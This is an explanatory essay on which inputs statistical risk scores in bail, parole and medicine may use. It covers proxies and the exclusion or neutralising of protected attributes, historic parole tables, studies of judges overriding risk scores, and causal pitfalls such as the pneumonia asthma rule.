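# What a Statistical Model Should Be Prevented from Using: Excluding and Constraining Inputs

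## What is a statistical risk model, and what does it mean to forbid it an input?

A statistical risk model estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date or default on a loan, or to have something happen to them, such as a hospital stay, based on what happened to other people with similar records. Courts and parole boards in the United States use such models to help decide whom to release, and lenders, insurers, hospitals and employers also use them to make decisions. A model's inputs, or features, are the recorded facts about a person that it uses. Someone has to choose them, and accuracy is only one reason to choose an input or leave it out. Many people would object to a bail score that counted a defendant's race, even if that made the score more accurate.

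To build a model, statisticians collect past cases whose outcomes they already know. Each case has inputs and a label, the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict. A fitting procedure then looks for the input weights that make the weighted total track the label as closely as possible across all the cases. The model applies the same weights to a new person's inputs, and the total is that person's score.

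In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) write x for a person's inputs and Y for the outcome. The true risk is r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), and the score s(x) approximates it, sometimes only loosely. An institution then picks a threshold t and acts on everyone with s(x) ≥ t, for instance by detaining them. Past cases cannot determine t, because it depends on how much risk the institution is willing to accept.

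The label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict, deserves as much scrutiny as the inputs. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its files record who was arrested. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct, especially for minor offences such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. This gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters is called label bias. Fitting the model more closely to the data does not remove the bias, because it only makes the model better at predicting arrests.

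### A bail score worked by hand

Many real scores are simple enough to add up on paper. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) describes one that American judges consult at bail hearings. Its nine factors all concern the person's age, current charge or court record. To predict a new arrest before trial, it gives three points for a charge already pending, two for being 22 or younger, two for an earlier sentence to incarceration, and smaller amounts for past convictions and missed court dates. The total, from 0 to 13, converts to a scale of one to six. The weights are based on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). A county may attach recommended release conditions to each level, but the judge can depart from them.

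The invented score below has the same format as the real one but adds two inputs, home district and membership of a social group, as examples of inputs that could be forbidden. Its label is a new arrest before trial, and a total of six or more leads to a recommendation to detain.

| Input | Points | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 (aged 21) | 0 (aged 40) |
| Charge already pending | 3 | 0 | 3 |
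| Prior convictions: none / one or two / three or more | 0 / 2 / 1 | 2 (one) | 0 (none) |
| Lives in Eastside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Belongs to group B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 6 |

Avery goes home and Blake stays in jail. Two of Blake's six points come from belonging to group B, and without them Blake would go home too.

The builders turn points into a probability by counting how many past defendants with each score had the outcome. If 30 of every 100 past defendants with six points were arrested again before trial, then six points means a risk of 30 percent. The score is calibrated if the predicted risks match the actual rates among new defendants, so that about 30 percent of those given a risk of 30 percent are arrested again. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a stricter definition, which requires this match within each protected group as well.

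In this example, group membership is a protected attribute, which is a characteristic that law or policy singles out, such as race or sex. An Eastside address is a proxy for group membership, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one (stricter definitions exist). Suppose half of all defendants live in Eastside, half of those belong to group B, and nobody from elsewhere does. Knowing that a defendant lives in Eastside then raises the probability that they belong to group B from one in four to one in two.

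### Excluding, neutralising and constraining

Suppose the county now forbids the score from using group membership. The obvious way to comply is exclusion, which means deleting that column from the data and fitting the weights again. Without the column, the fitting procedure can't distinguish between Eastside's two halves. Residents in group B used to get three points for district and group together, and their neighbours got one. If their records are otherwise alike, the best fit for both is the average, so living in Eastside now adds two points instead of one.

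Blake's score drops from six to five and Blake goes home, but Avery's rises from five to six and Avery stays in jail, though Avery never belonged to group B and nothing in Avery's record has changed. Half of the forbidden input's weight has moved onto the address, so it now adds to the score of everyone in the district.

Neutralising avoids this. The builders keep the group column while fitting the model, so Eastside gets a weight of one point and group B gets two. When they score people, they replace the group points with the same allowance for everybody. This allowance is the average of the group points, which is half a point because a quarter of defendants belong to group B. Avery scores 5.5 and Blake 4.5, so both go home.

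Both remedies pass the usual formal test, so the difference between them is easy to miss. The test, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call anti-classification, requires that two people who match on every unprotected input get the same decision. Once group membership no longer enters the sum, any two defendants with the same age, charges, convictions and address get the same decision, whether the builders excluded the input or neutralised it. The test compares people within one scoring rule, so the result doesn't depend on how the address got its weight, which is all that separates Avery's six from Avery's 5.5.

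After neutralising, an Eastside address still adds one point to a defendant's score. That point reflects a difference in new arrests between Eastside and other districts among people of the same group, and the difference may exist only because police patrol Eastside more heavily. Everyone in group B lives in Eastside and gets the point, but only a third of the other defendants do. Someone who thinks a ban on using group membership should also prevent this disparity will want the address removed, or its weight reduced until the groups' scores are even. Others will say the point should stay because the address helps predict new arrests. Much of the dispute over proxies is about what "no influence" should mean.

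A restriction on direction, by contrast, leaves the input in the score. In the invented table, one or two prior convictions add two points but, oddly, three or more add only one. A defendant with four convictions but otherwise just like Avery would score four points, one fewer than Avery. Such a pattern can get into the data without anyone intending it. If judges jail most people with long records before trial, the past cases will include only the few such people whom judges thought safe enough to release, and those few may well have done better than average.

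A monotonicity constraint rules the pattern out by requiring that more convictions, with everything else held fixed, never lower the score. The fitting procedure then finds the best weights that obey this rule. When the data would otherwise give the category with more convictions a lower weight, both categories get the same weight. If they contain equal numbers of people with otherwise similar records, that weight is 1.5. On the original table, Avery and the defendant with four convictions would then each have 4.5 points. The constraint does not limit how much convictions can count. It also leaves group B's two points in place, so an authority worried about both problems would have to impose two restrictions.

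### The Chicago parole tables

People were adding up scores like this long before computers. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, traces the idea to a 1923 paper in which Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates and calculating the violation rate at each score. The first table to reach a parole board came out of a scandal. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that inmates escaping from an Illinois prison in 1926 killed a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission that included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago.

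Burgess compared the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, on 21 factors. A man got one point for each factor on which his category had a below-average violation rate. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent violated parole; of the 25 men with four or fewer, 76 percent did. The Illinois parole board began using the method in 1932 and 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) described how a prison actuary gave the board a violation rate for each candidate's group, and warned the board against applying the figure "too mechanically".

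The choice of factors is what now looks strange. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, reprints the list of those Burgess studied. Next to the offence and the criminal record stand the nationality of the man's father, whether he came from a broken home, his marital status, his type of neighbourhood, his "mental age" and his "social type". Some of the violation rates by social type, in percent, were these:

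| Social type | Pontiac | Menard | Joliet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 22.1 | 26.5 | 28.4 |
| Farm boy | 11.0 | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Hobo | 14.3 | 46.8 | 70.5 |
| Recent immigrant | 36.8 | 16.7 | 4.0 |

Farm boys did well everywhere. Hobos were better risks than average at Pontiac but terrible risks at Joliet, and the reverse was true of recent immigrants. The table doesn't give counts for the categories, so chance may explain part of this difference. Either way, it is a poor basis for a fixed point.

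Burgess reported no violation rates by race, but his unpublished notes, which Stevenson and Cox cite, show that the neighbourhood factor had separate categories for Black neighbourhoods and Black rooming-house districts. Clark Tibbitts, his former research assistant, included race directly in his 1931 table for Pontiac, which sorted characteristics into "white marks" and "black marks". A youth got one black mark for being Black (the protected attribute) and another for coming from or returning to a Black community (its proxy).

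Stevenson and Cox argue that statistical risk assessment grew out of eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime is committed by people born defective. Burgess did belong to the American Eugenics Society, but the early studies seldom stated a eugenic purpose. The evidence for the influence is mostly the studies' vocabulary and what the researchers believed and wrote elsewhere. Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins alone condemn today's tools.

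The tables also had problems with accuracy. Schuessler reports that 1,108 Illinois parolees from 1939 and 1940 had violation rates about 13 percent lower on average than the state's 1938 table had projected. The table had lost its calibration because parole outcomes were improving at every score level. Across 22 published tables, using the table instead of making the same prediction for everyone cut errors by only 16 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin, another sociologist in the Chicago tradition, rebuilt the Illinois table with 12 items, and it predicted as well as one with Burgess's 21.

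Many inputs could therefore be removed without making predictions less accurate. But the inputs removed were those that failed statistical tests, and nobody sorted them by fairness. Social type, with categories such as "floater" and "drunkard", stayed in the Illinois table because it separated violators from the rest better than most of the other factors.

Harcourt describes the same process over the following decades, as the tables used fewer factors and relied more on criminal history. The federal Salient Factor Score of the 1970s had seven factors, most of them about earlier offending. Harcourt attributes the change to a search for efficient prediction, and California's first table supports his explanation, since it had just four factors: prior commitments, type of offence, number of escapes, and race. The nine factors of today's Public Safety Assessment exclude race, address, and anything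 about jobs, marriage or parents.

### Which inputs predict, and which may be used

Past cases can show whether an input helps predict the outcome. Ohlin could drop items from the table and see whether its predictions got worse, and anyone with the data could repeat the test. Deciding whether an institution should be allowed to use a predictive input requires a different kind of argument.

A risk score reflects how often an outcome occurred among other people who share a defendant's recorded features. Jorgensen argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that using the score to detain someone therefore burdens that person because of what others did. Jorgensen thinks this can be acceptable in principle, but only if people can know in advance which inputs count and can act to avoid them. Unchosen characteristics fail that condition however well they predict the outcome, so the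 Public Safety Assessment would have to drop the two points it gives for being 22 or younger.

Corbett-Davies and Goel, by contrast, hold that a fair score often has to include protected attributes such as sex. Women commit fewer new violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex can overstate the risk that women pose and lead judges to treat them too harshly. Jorgensen's condition would bar sex as an input because, like age, it is not a matter of choice. The disagreement is about what a defendant is owed, so a larger sample of past cases would not settle it.

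## What do judges weigh that a risk model leaves out?

Judges can usually override a risk score's recommendation. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that a judge has information about the defendant that the score left out. That can be true in three different ways.

A risk model sometimes leaves out a fact because nobody recorded it. A defendant may have missed a court date because he was in jail in another county, but the court's database shows only that he missed it. If clerks recorded the reason, a later model could use it.

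Sometimes the fact is on record but too rare for a model to learn from. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, so the 90 percent no longer makes sense. Adding broken legs to the formula wouldn't help much, because too few past cases would include one. If one defendant in 10,000 has some unusual feature, a dataset of 20,000 cases contains about two such people, and the rate of new arrests among two people can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A judge doesn't need the rate, because she already understands how a fact like a broken leg changes the prediction. Each such fact is rare, but there are so many kinds that a busy judge may meet one fairly often. Meehl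 still thought people should seldom act on them. He wrote in 1957 that when a person disagrees with a formula's prediction, the person's judgment should be used if the exception is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

Judges also weigh considerations that are not predictions. Suppose two defendants have the same risk, but one is the only carer of a small child. Jailing her does more harm, which is a reason to accept more risk before detaining her. In the notation of the last section, her hardship is a reason to raise the threshold t, but it does not change her risk r(x). Judges may also consider blame, which depends on what someone has done and how far they could help it, and mercy, which means treating someone more gently than they could demand under the rules. A larger dataset would not bring hardship, blame or mercy into a risk score, because they are not estimates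 of risk.

Whether a judge may act on such reasons depends on the kind of decision. At sentencing, American judges may pursue several aims at once. Bail law is often narrower. In some places, judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct before trial.

### Rules, standards and the Harris County magistrates

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance which facts matter and what follows from them, while a standard sets out what the decision-maker should look for and leaves the rest to judgment. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, uses both for misdemeanour bail. Under a 2019 court settlement, officials must release most people promptly after arrest, with no hearing and no discretion. People in six categories, such as those facing domestic violence charges or a new charge while on pretrial release, go before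 a magistrate instead. The magistrate may require money for their release only on "clear and convincing evidence" that they might flee or endanger the public, and must judge whether the evidence meets that standard.

A risk score is a rule, though it can include more factors than most legal rules. Two people with identical inputs get identical scores, even if one of them has a broken leg. A standard leaves room to consider the broken leg, but the result depends on who applies it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes this as an ongoing dilemma for judges, police officers and welfare workers, who are supposed to treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances, a response that some philosophers and lawyers regard as a right.

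The choice would matter less if judges applying a standard were already following rules of their own. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the rulings of 21 magistrates in 22,361 Harris County cases from 2020 to 2025. In each case the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying first, or required a secured bond, which has to be paid for. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases.

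For each magistrate, the researchers used a program to list every small decision tree that fit the rulings nearly as well as the best one. A decision tree predicts a ruling from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has an earlier warrant. These trees had at most five levels of questions. The researchers called a ruling "unexplainable" if every tree on that magistrate's list predicted it wrongly. The share of rulings that met this definition ranged from 2 to 33 percent across magistrates and was about 18 percent overall.

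The researchers then read the hearing records behind 100 of the unexplainable rulings and found a reason in every one. Some were clerical errors. On one form somebody had ticked more than one type of bond, so the database showed a personal bond although the magistrate's notes argued against it. Others depended on events outside the county, such as a defendant missing court because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest involved details raised at the hearing that the database had no place for. Of two men facing the same class of family assault charge, one had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and he got a personal bond, but the other was denied one after he had repeatedly punched his wife and also hit their three-month-old child.

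Manchanda and colleagues call all three causes noise. That word fits the clerical errors, but a magistrate holding a hearing is supposed to notice how severe an assault was. They also give no count for each cause, so we can't tell from their sample how often an unexplainable ruling reflected careful judgment rather than a badly completed form. They don't report reading a comparable sample of rulings that the trees predicted correctly, and those files may contain just as many striking details that didn't affect the ruling.

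With the unexplainable rulings removed, a single small tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. That figure is higher than it would otherwise be, because the removed rulings were the ones no good tree could predict. Age was an important input for every magistrate, and the number of earlier warrants was important for 19. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the top 15 inputs for 12 of them. This does not prove that those 12 acted on race, because race could stand in for something the database lacks. Still, judges may weigh inputs that no county would put in a published formula.

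The formulas also differed from one magistrate to the next. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees fitted to one magistrate disagreed with those fitted to another in 94 percent of cases. The researchers also compared actual rulings by matching each case with two similar ones, one before the same magistrate and one before a different magistrate. The same magistrate ruled the same way 76 percent of the time. A different magistrate did so about 55 percent of the time, a rate the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

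However, the benchmark for guessing should be about 71 percent, not 50, because two rulings picked at random will agree that often when 82.5 percent of rulings go one way (0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71). By that benchmark, 76 percent is only slightly better than chance, and 55 percent is worse. The second figure is probably below chance because the matched cases had a different mix of rulings from the full set, since the researchers drew about 1,000 matches for every pair of magistrates, however many cases each had heard. The gap between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone, because both come from the same matches. But differences in the kinds of cases each magistrate heard may explain part of the gap, since a program given only a case's features could name the magistrate 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent by chance.

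### Do judges who see more decide better?

The hearing records show that magistrates had relevant facts that the database lacked, but they may not have used those facts well. The Harris County study could not test whether they did, because it compared rulings only with other rulings, not with what defendants did afterward.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a risk score for each defendant, with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the people recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those recommended for detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

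The researchers held leniency fixed, because lenient judges take more chances and counting overrides that turned out badly would be unfair to them. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the tool only because she is more lenient than its designers would do as well as the score, and she could do better only by choosing more accurately whom to release.

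Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, so the comparison needs an estimate. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below various score cutoffs.

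Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, with a standard error of six percentage points, and they give the same share in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct, about 15 percent of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the standard error there is 14 points. According to the fitted line, releasing everyone would have led to misconduct in 14.7 percent of cases, compared with 15.9 percent among the people the judges released. This would mean that the people they detained were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

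The other 10 percent of judges beat the score, and their success didn't come from reading the recorded inputs more cleverly. The researchers sorted the judges into a group likely to be better than the score and a group likely to be worse. Both groups overrode about equally often, and they gave similar weight to the score's own inputs. The researchers then built a formula from each group's past rulings, using only those inputs, and compared it with what the group had really done. These are the changes in misconduct relative to the score, in percentage points:

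| | Formula built from their rulings | Their actual rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate judges | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| More accurate judges | +0.2 | −1.5 |

The less accurate judges would have done better by mechanically following their own habits. Whatever else they considered made their decisions worse, while the more accurate judges made better decisions by going beyond their habits. Some of this contrast could be luck, since the researchers sorted the judges by results. But luck can't explain all of it, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (correlation 0.64).

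The two groups differed partly in which facts they treated as reasons to depart from the model's prediction. The less accurate judges were warier of people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to news. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more accurate judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money troubles, and less on race.

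These judges would be hard to pick out in advance. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who would beat the score. Only a background in law enforcement did, and former police officers were less likely to beat it.

The result may not apply to courts where judges spend more time with defendants. The judges in this court generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They had more information than the score contained but saw little of the defendant. A judge who questions people at length might find more real exceptions, or might just find more details, such as out-of-state addresses, that are not real exceptions.

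### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment on the Public Safety Assessment, the score described in the last section. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges were given the score in a random half of first hearings. They chose mainly between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing up front, and cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

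The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, because the law requires a human to decide. But the researchers knew what the score would have recommended in every case. If it recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond instead, they could see whether the person was arrested again. If it recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, nobody can know what the person would have done without cash bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possibilities and reported a range.

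The first column below is calculated from counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. An error here means either cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again without it, or a signature bond for someone who was then arrested again.

| | Cases with cash bail | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25% | (baseline) |
| Judge with the score | 26% | No significant difference |
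| Score alone | 36% | More needless cash bail; no clear difference in releases followed by a new arrest |

Judges agreed with the score's recommendation in 76 percent of cases when they saw it and 70 percent when they did not, but seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the score alone would have led to more needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The comparison was inconclusive at lower values, and the score alone was not clearly better at any value they tried.

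*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, reaches a similar conclusion about the judge with the score. Seeing the score changed the judge's decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new arrests, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge could see the score and 58 percent when the judge could not. But new arrests followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. The score did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour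 of only about 5 percent of people, so better bail decisions could not have prevented much.

The score did better than most judges in one city and worse than the judges in Dane County, but the two comparisons measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the score chose whom to release. The Dane County analysis used the score's recommendations without adjustment, and they were for cash bail far more often than the judges' decisions were. A decision-maker who imposes less bail will impose less needless bail, even with no special insight into defendants. The Dane County result is therefore a good reason not to let that score decide by itself, but only weak evidence that the judges noticed something the score left out.

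Combining people with models has also disappointed in fields other than bail. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which pools results from many experiments, reports that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Just overrides, and oversight as an excuse

All these measures of accuracy count misconduct. If a judge releases a mother because her son has nobody else to care for him, and she then misses a hearing, the release counts as a mistake, just as it would if the judge had misread the file. That may be fair where the law makes misconduct the only question. But sentencing has several aims, and Angelova and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say whether discretion improved a decision.

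*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research on a sentencing risk score used in Virginia. The research found that the score would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but that judges systematically departed from it. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less to blame. A study that counted only new crimes could therefore treat as errors the overrides that people who believe in mercy would most want to keep. Discretion did not guarantee justice, however, since the same research found that judges using the score gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.

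A judge who overrides a risk score can bring back an input that the designers excluded, and a ban that covers only the model doesn't prevent this. The mid-Atlantic city's score did not use race, but the judges' report showed the defendant's race on the same page as the score, and the less accurate judges said they gave race more weight.

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on a human to make the final decision. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that they have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spot a mistaken prediction. Second, because the policies assume that people can, an agency may adopt a faulty tool on the ground that a human has the final say, then blame that human when something goes wrong. Courts have reasoned similarly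 to these policies. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score to be used at sentencing provided that the score did not determine the sentence.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing score introduced in 2020 and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the display to a small box. For people with either a low or a high score, the box says "Additional Information", which is a suggestion that the judge order a fuller report. The box doesn't show the score or whether it is low or high, so it is hard to see how a judge with formal oversight could correct it.

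The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city show that some people can improve on a score, which is evidence against the most sweeping version of Green's complaint. But if every judge can override the score, so can the majority who made things worse. Green proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it justify using one at all, publish evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. He would not let algorithms decide alone. An agency whose score contained an objectionable input would then have to defend the input itself, and could not simply answer that a judge is free to disregard the result.

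## How can a score be accurate and consistent and still morally wrong?

Acting on a score can be wrong even when an input makes the score more accurate and people with the same record get the same score. An agency that has to defend the input will probably start with those two points.

Consistency alone is little evidence that a score is morally right. A score that added three points for every red-haired defendant would be consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard made a similar point about whole systems of values with his "ideally coherent Caligula", a tyrant who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose beliefs and aims never contradict each other. Nobody could show him that his cruelty conflicts with his other views, yet most people would still say he is wrong. Sharon Street, who believes that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, accepts in a 2009 paper that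 such a Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argues that this sounds absurd because we imagine a human tyrant, who would almost certainly have other values that conflict with the cruelty. A Caligula without them would be far more alien, and the rest of us, given our own values, would still have strong reason to stop him. So even on Street's view, the consistency of his judgements gives nobody else a reason to accept them.

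Accuracy is a better defence of a score than consistency, because anyone deciding about a risk needs to know how large it is. But a score counts as accurate if its predictions match the recorded outcomes, and whether to act on those predictions can depend on things other than that match.

### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

American courts use commercial risk scores called COMPAS for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. The company behind them, Equivant, has named the inputs to its violence score but keeps the weights secret. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, worked backwards from the scores to find out what drives them. They used 4,020 cases from Broward County, Florida, where officials had scored defendants before trial in 2013 and 2014. For each case they tried to predict the score from seven factors: age,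 current charge, juvenile record, number of prior arrests, prior imprisonment, race and sex. They measured each factor's influence by how much of the variation in scores it explained. This does not measure how well the scores predict crime.

| Factors used to predict the violence score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| All seven | 72% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| Age alone | 57% |
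| Current charge and criminal history | about 20% |
| Race and sex | 10% |

Adding age to the other six factors explained a further 48 percent of the variation, while no other factor added more than 5 percent. Age mattered less in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind, where age alone explained 27 percent.

Some of the share attributed to age may belong to inputs the researchers could not see, such as employment, which probably varies with age. Stevenson and Slobogin answer that young people get higher scores either way. They also report that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but that ratio means little because the raw scores were negative and the researchers added five to each to make them positive. A different constant would have given a different ratio.

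Formulas that are public also give age a lot of weight. On Virginia's sentencing worksheet for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old gets 21 more points than a 50-year-old with the same record, while three or more adult felony convictions add only 15.

A risk score that counts youth against a defendant may predict accurately. Violent crime falls steeply with age, and an 18-year-old with no violent record may be as likely to commit a violent crime as a 40-year-old with several violent convictions. But sentencing law often treats youth as a reason for leniency. The US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for juvenile offenders in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), partly because it considered them less to blame. Several states also have milder rules for adults under 21 or 25. The reasons for this leniency include young people's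 impulsiveness and susceptibility to peer pressure, which also make them more likely to offend.

Judges differ in how they respond to an offender's age. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 sentencing studies, which found that older offenders got longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies and younger offenders did in 57 percent.

Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge may sometimes count youth both for and against an offender, if the law tells judges to punish people as they deserve and also to protect the public. They worry that judges will also count it against the offender's character. They imagine James, an 18-year-old charged with possessing marijuana, and Carl, a 40-year-old charged with aggravated assault who has a conviction for armed robbery. Both could get the same violence score. A judge who sees "high risk" next to James's name may think he is a bad person,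 even though the label mostly reflects his age.

They compare this to a Florida death penalty case about mental illness, which can also raise risk and lower blame. In *Huckaby v. State* (1977), a trial judge had sentenced a man to death for raping a child, after finding three aggravating circumstances and no mitigating ones. The Supreme Court of Florida found two mitigating circumstances, because severe mental illness had influenced the crime and impaired the man's self-control. It rejected one aggravating circumstance, a prediction that he would rape again, because the state's death penalty statute did not list future danger. That left two on each side. The court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment because the cruelty of the crime and the harm to his family were "the direct consequence of his mental illness".

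Stevenson and Slobogin get some of the facts wrong. They call the crime a murder and say the trial judge recognised the illness as mitigating. The ruling still supports their narrower claim, that a condition which lowers blame should not also raise blame through its effects. It doesn't establish that such a condition may never count as a sign of future risk, because the court rejected the prediction on other grounds. Their evidence that judges confuse risk with character is also fairly weak, since it consists mainly of court opinions that mention danger and character together. They didn't test how judges read a risk score.

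Their remedy is to show the judge the score together with the three factors that contributed most to it. For James, these would be his age, his pending charge and a missed court date, and for Carl, the violent charge, his violent record and his time in prison. Age would stay in the score, so the risk estimate would be as accurate as before, and the judge could decide how much a defendant's youth should count in their favor. Excluding age would settle that question in advance for everyone. It would also give James a lower risk estimate than the data support, unless other inputs, such as employment, acted as proxies for age.

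Their paper doesn't show whether disclosure would change sentences, but Virginia offers some indirect evidence. Judges there can see a defendant's age, though in a survey only 29 percent called themselves "very familiar" with the state's risk tool. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives figures from the Virginia research mentioned in the last section. After the state adopted the tool, sentences for offenders under 23 became 13 percent longer relative to those of older offenders. If judges had followed the tool completely, the increase would have been 60 percent. So the judges seem to have offset most of the effect of age without a breakdown of the score. A breakdown might help them offset the rest, but it would not help in a system where officials follow the score automatically.

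### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

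The label was sound because it recorded death, exactly the outcome the hospitals wanted to prevent. Arrests, by contrast, are a poor substitute for crime, and medical spending for illness. Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients would also have had intensive care and the rule would have improved the predictions.

To use invented numbers, suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it, while 10 percent of other patients die with ordinary hospital treatment. A model fitted to the records would predict a 5 percent risk of death for asthma patients and 10 percent for everyone else. A hospital that used these predictions to send its lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthma patients, and at least 20 percent of them would die.

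The mistake is about cause and effect. The model estimated how often asthma patients die when they get the usual care, and the hospital would have used that estimate to decide whether to give them the usual care. The hospital needed to know how often they would die if sent home, and the records could hardly show this if almost none of them had been sent home. In the notation used earlier, r(x) is the risk for people with inputs x under the treatment such people received in the past, which may differ from their risk under a new policy.

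The mistake is therefore a causal one first. Someone who cared only about reducing deaths, and not about fairness, would reject the asthma rule once they understood where it came from. They wouldn't have to weigh one value against another, as a judge does when sentencing an 18-year-old. The mistake becomes a moral one if people use such a model without checking how past treatment affected the outcomes, because patients would then die from an error that someone could have caught.

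The researchers did catch the asthma pattern, and they decided that their most accurate model, a neural network, was too risky to use on patients. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler model. But the workings of a neural network are hard to read, and this one had learned from the same records. It had probably picked up the asthma pattern, and it might have picked up similar ones that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that let doctors remove the asthma rule, and it revealed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

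Bail scores could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a county has always closely supervised people who have missed court before, and the supervision works. A model fitted to the county's records might rate these people as safe, and a judge relying on it might release them without the supervision that had made them safe.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

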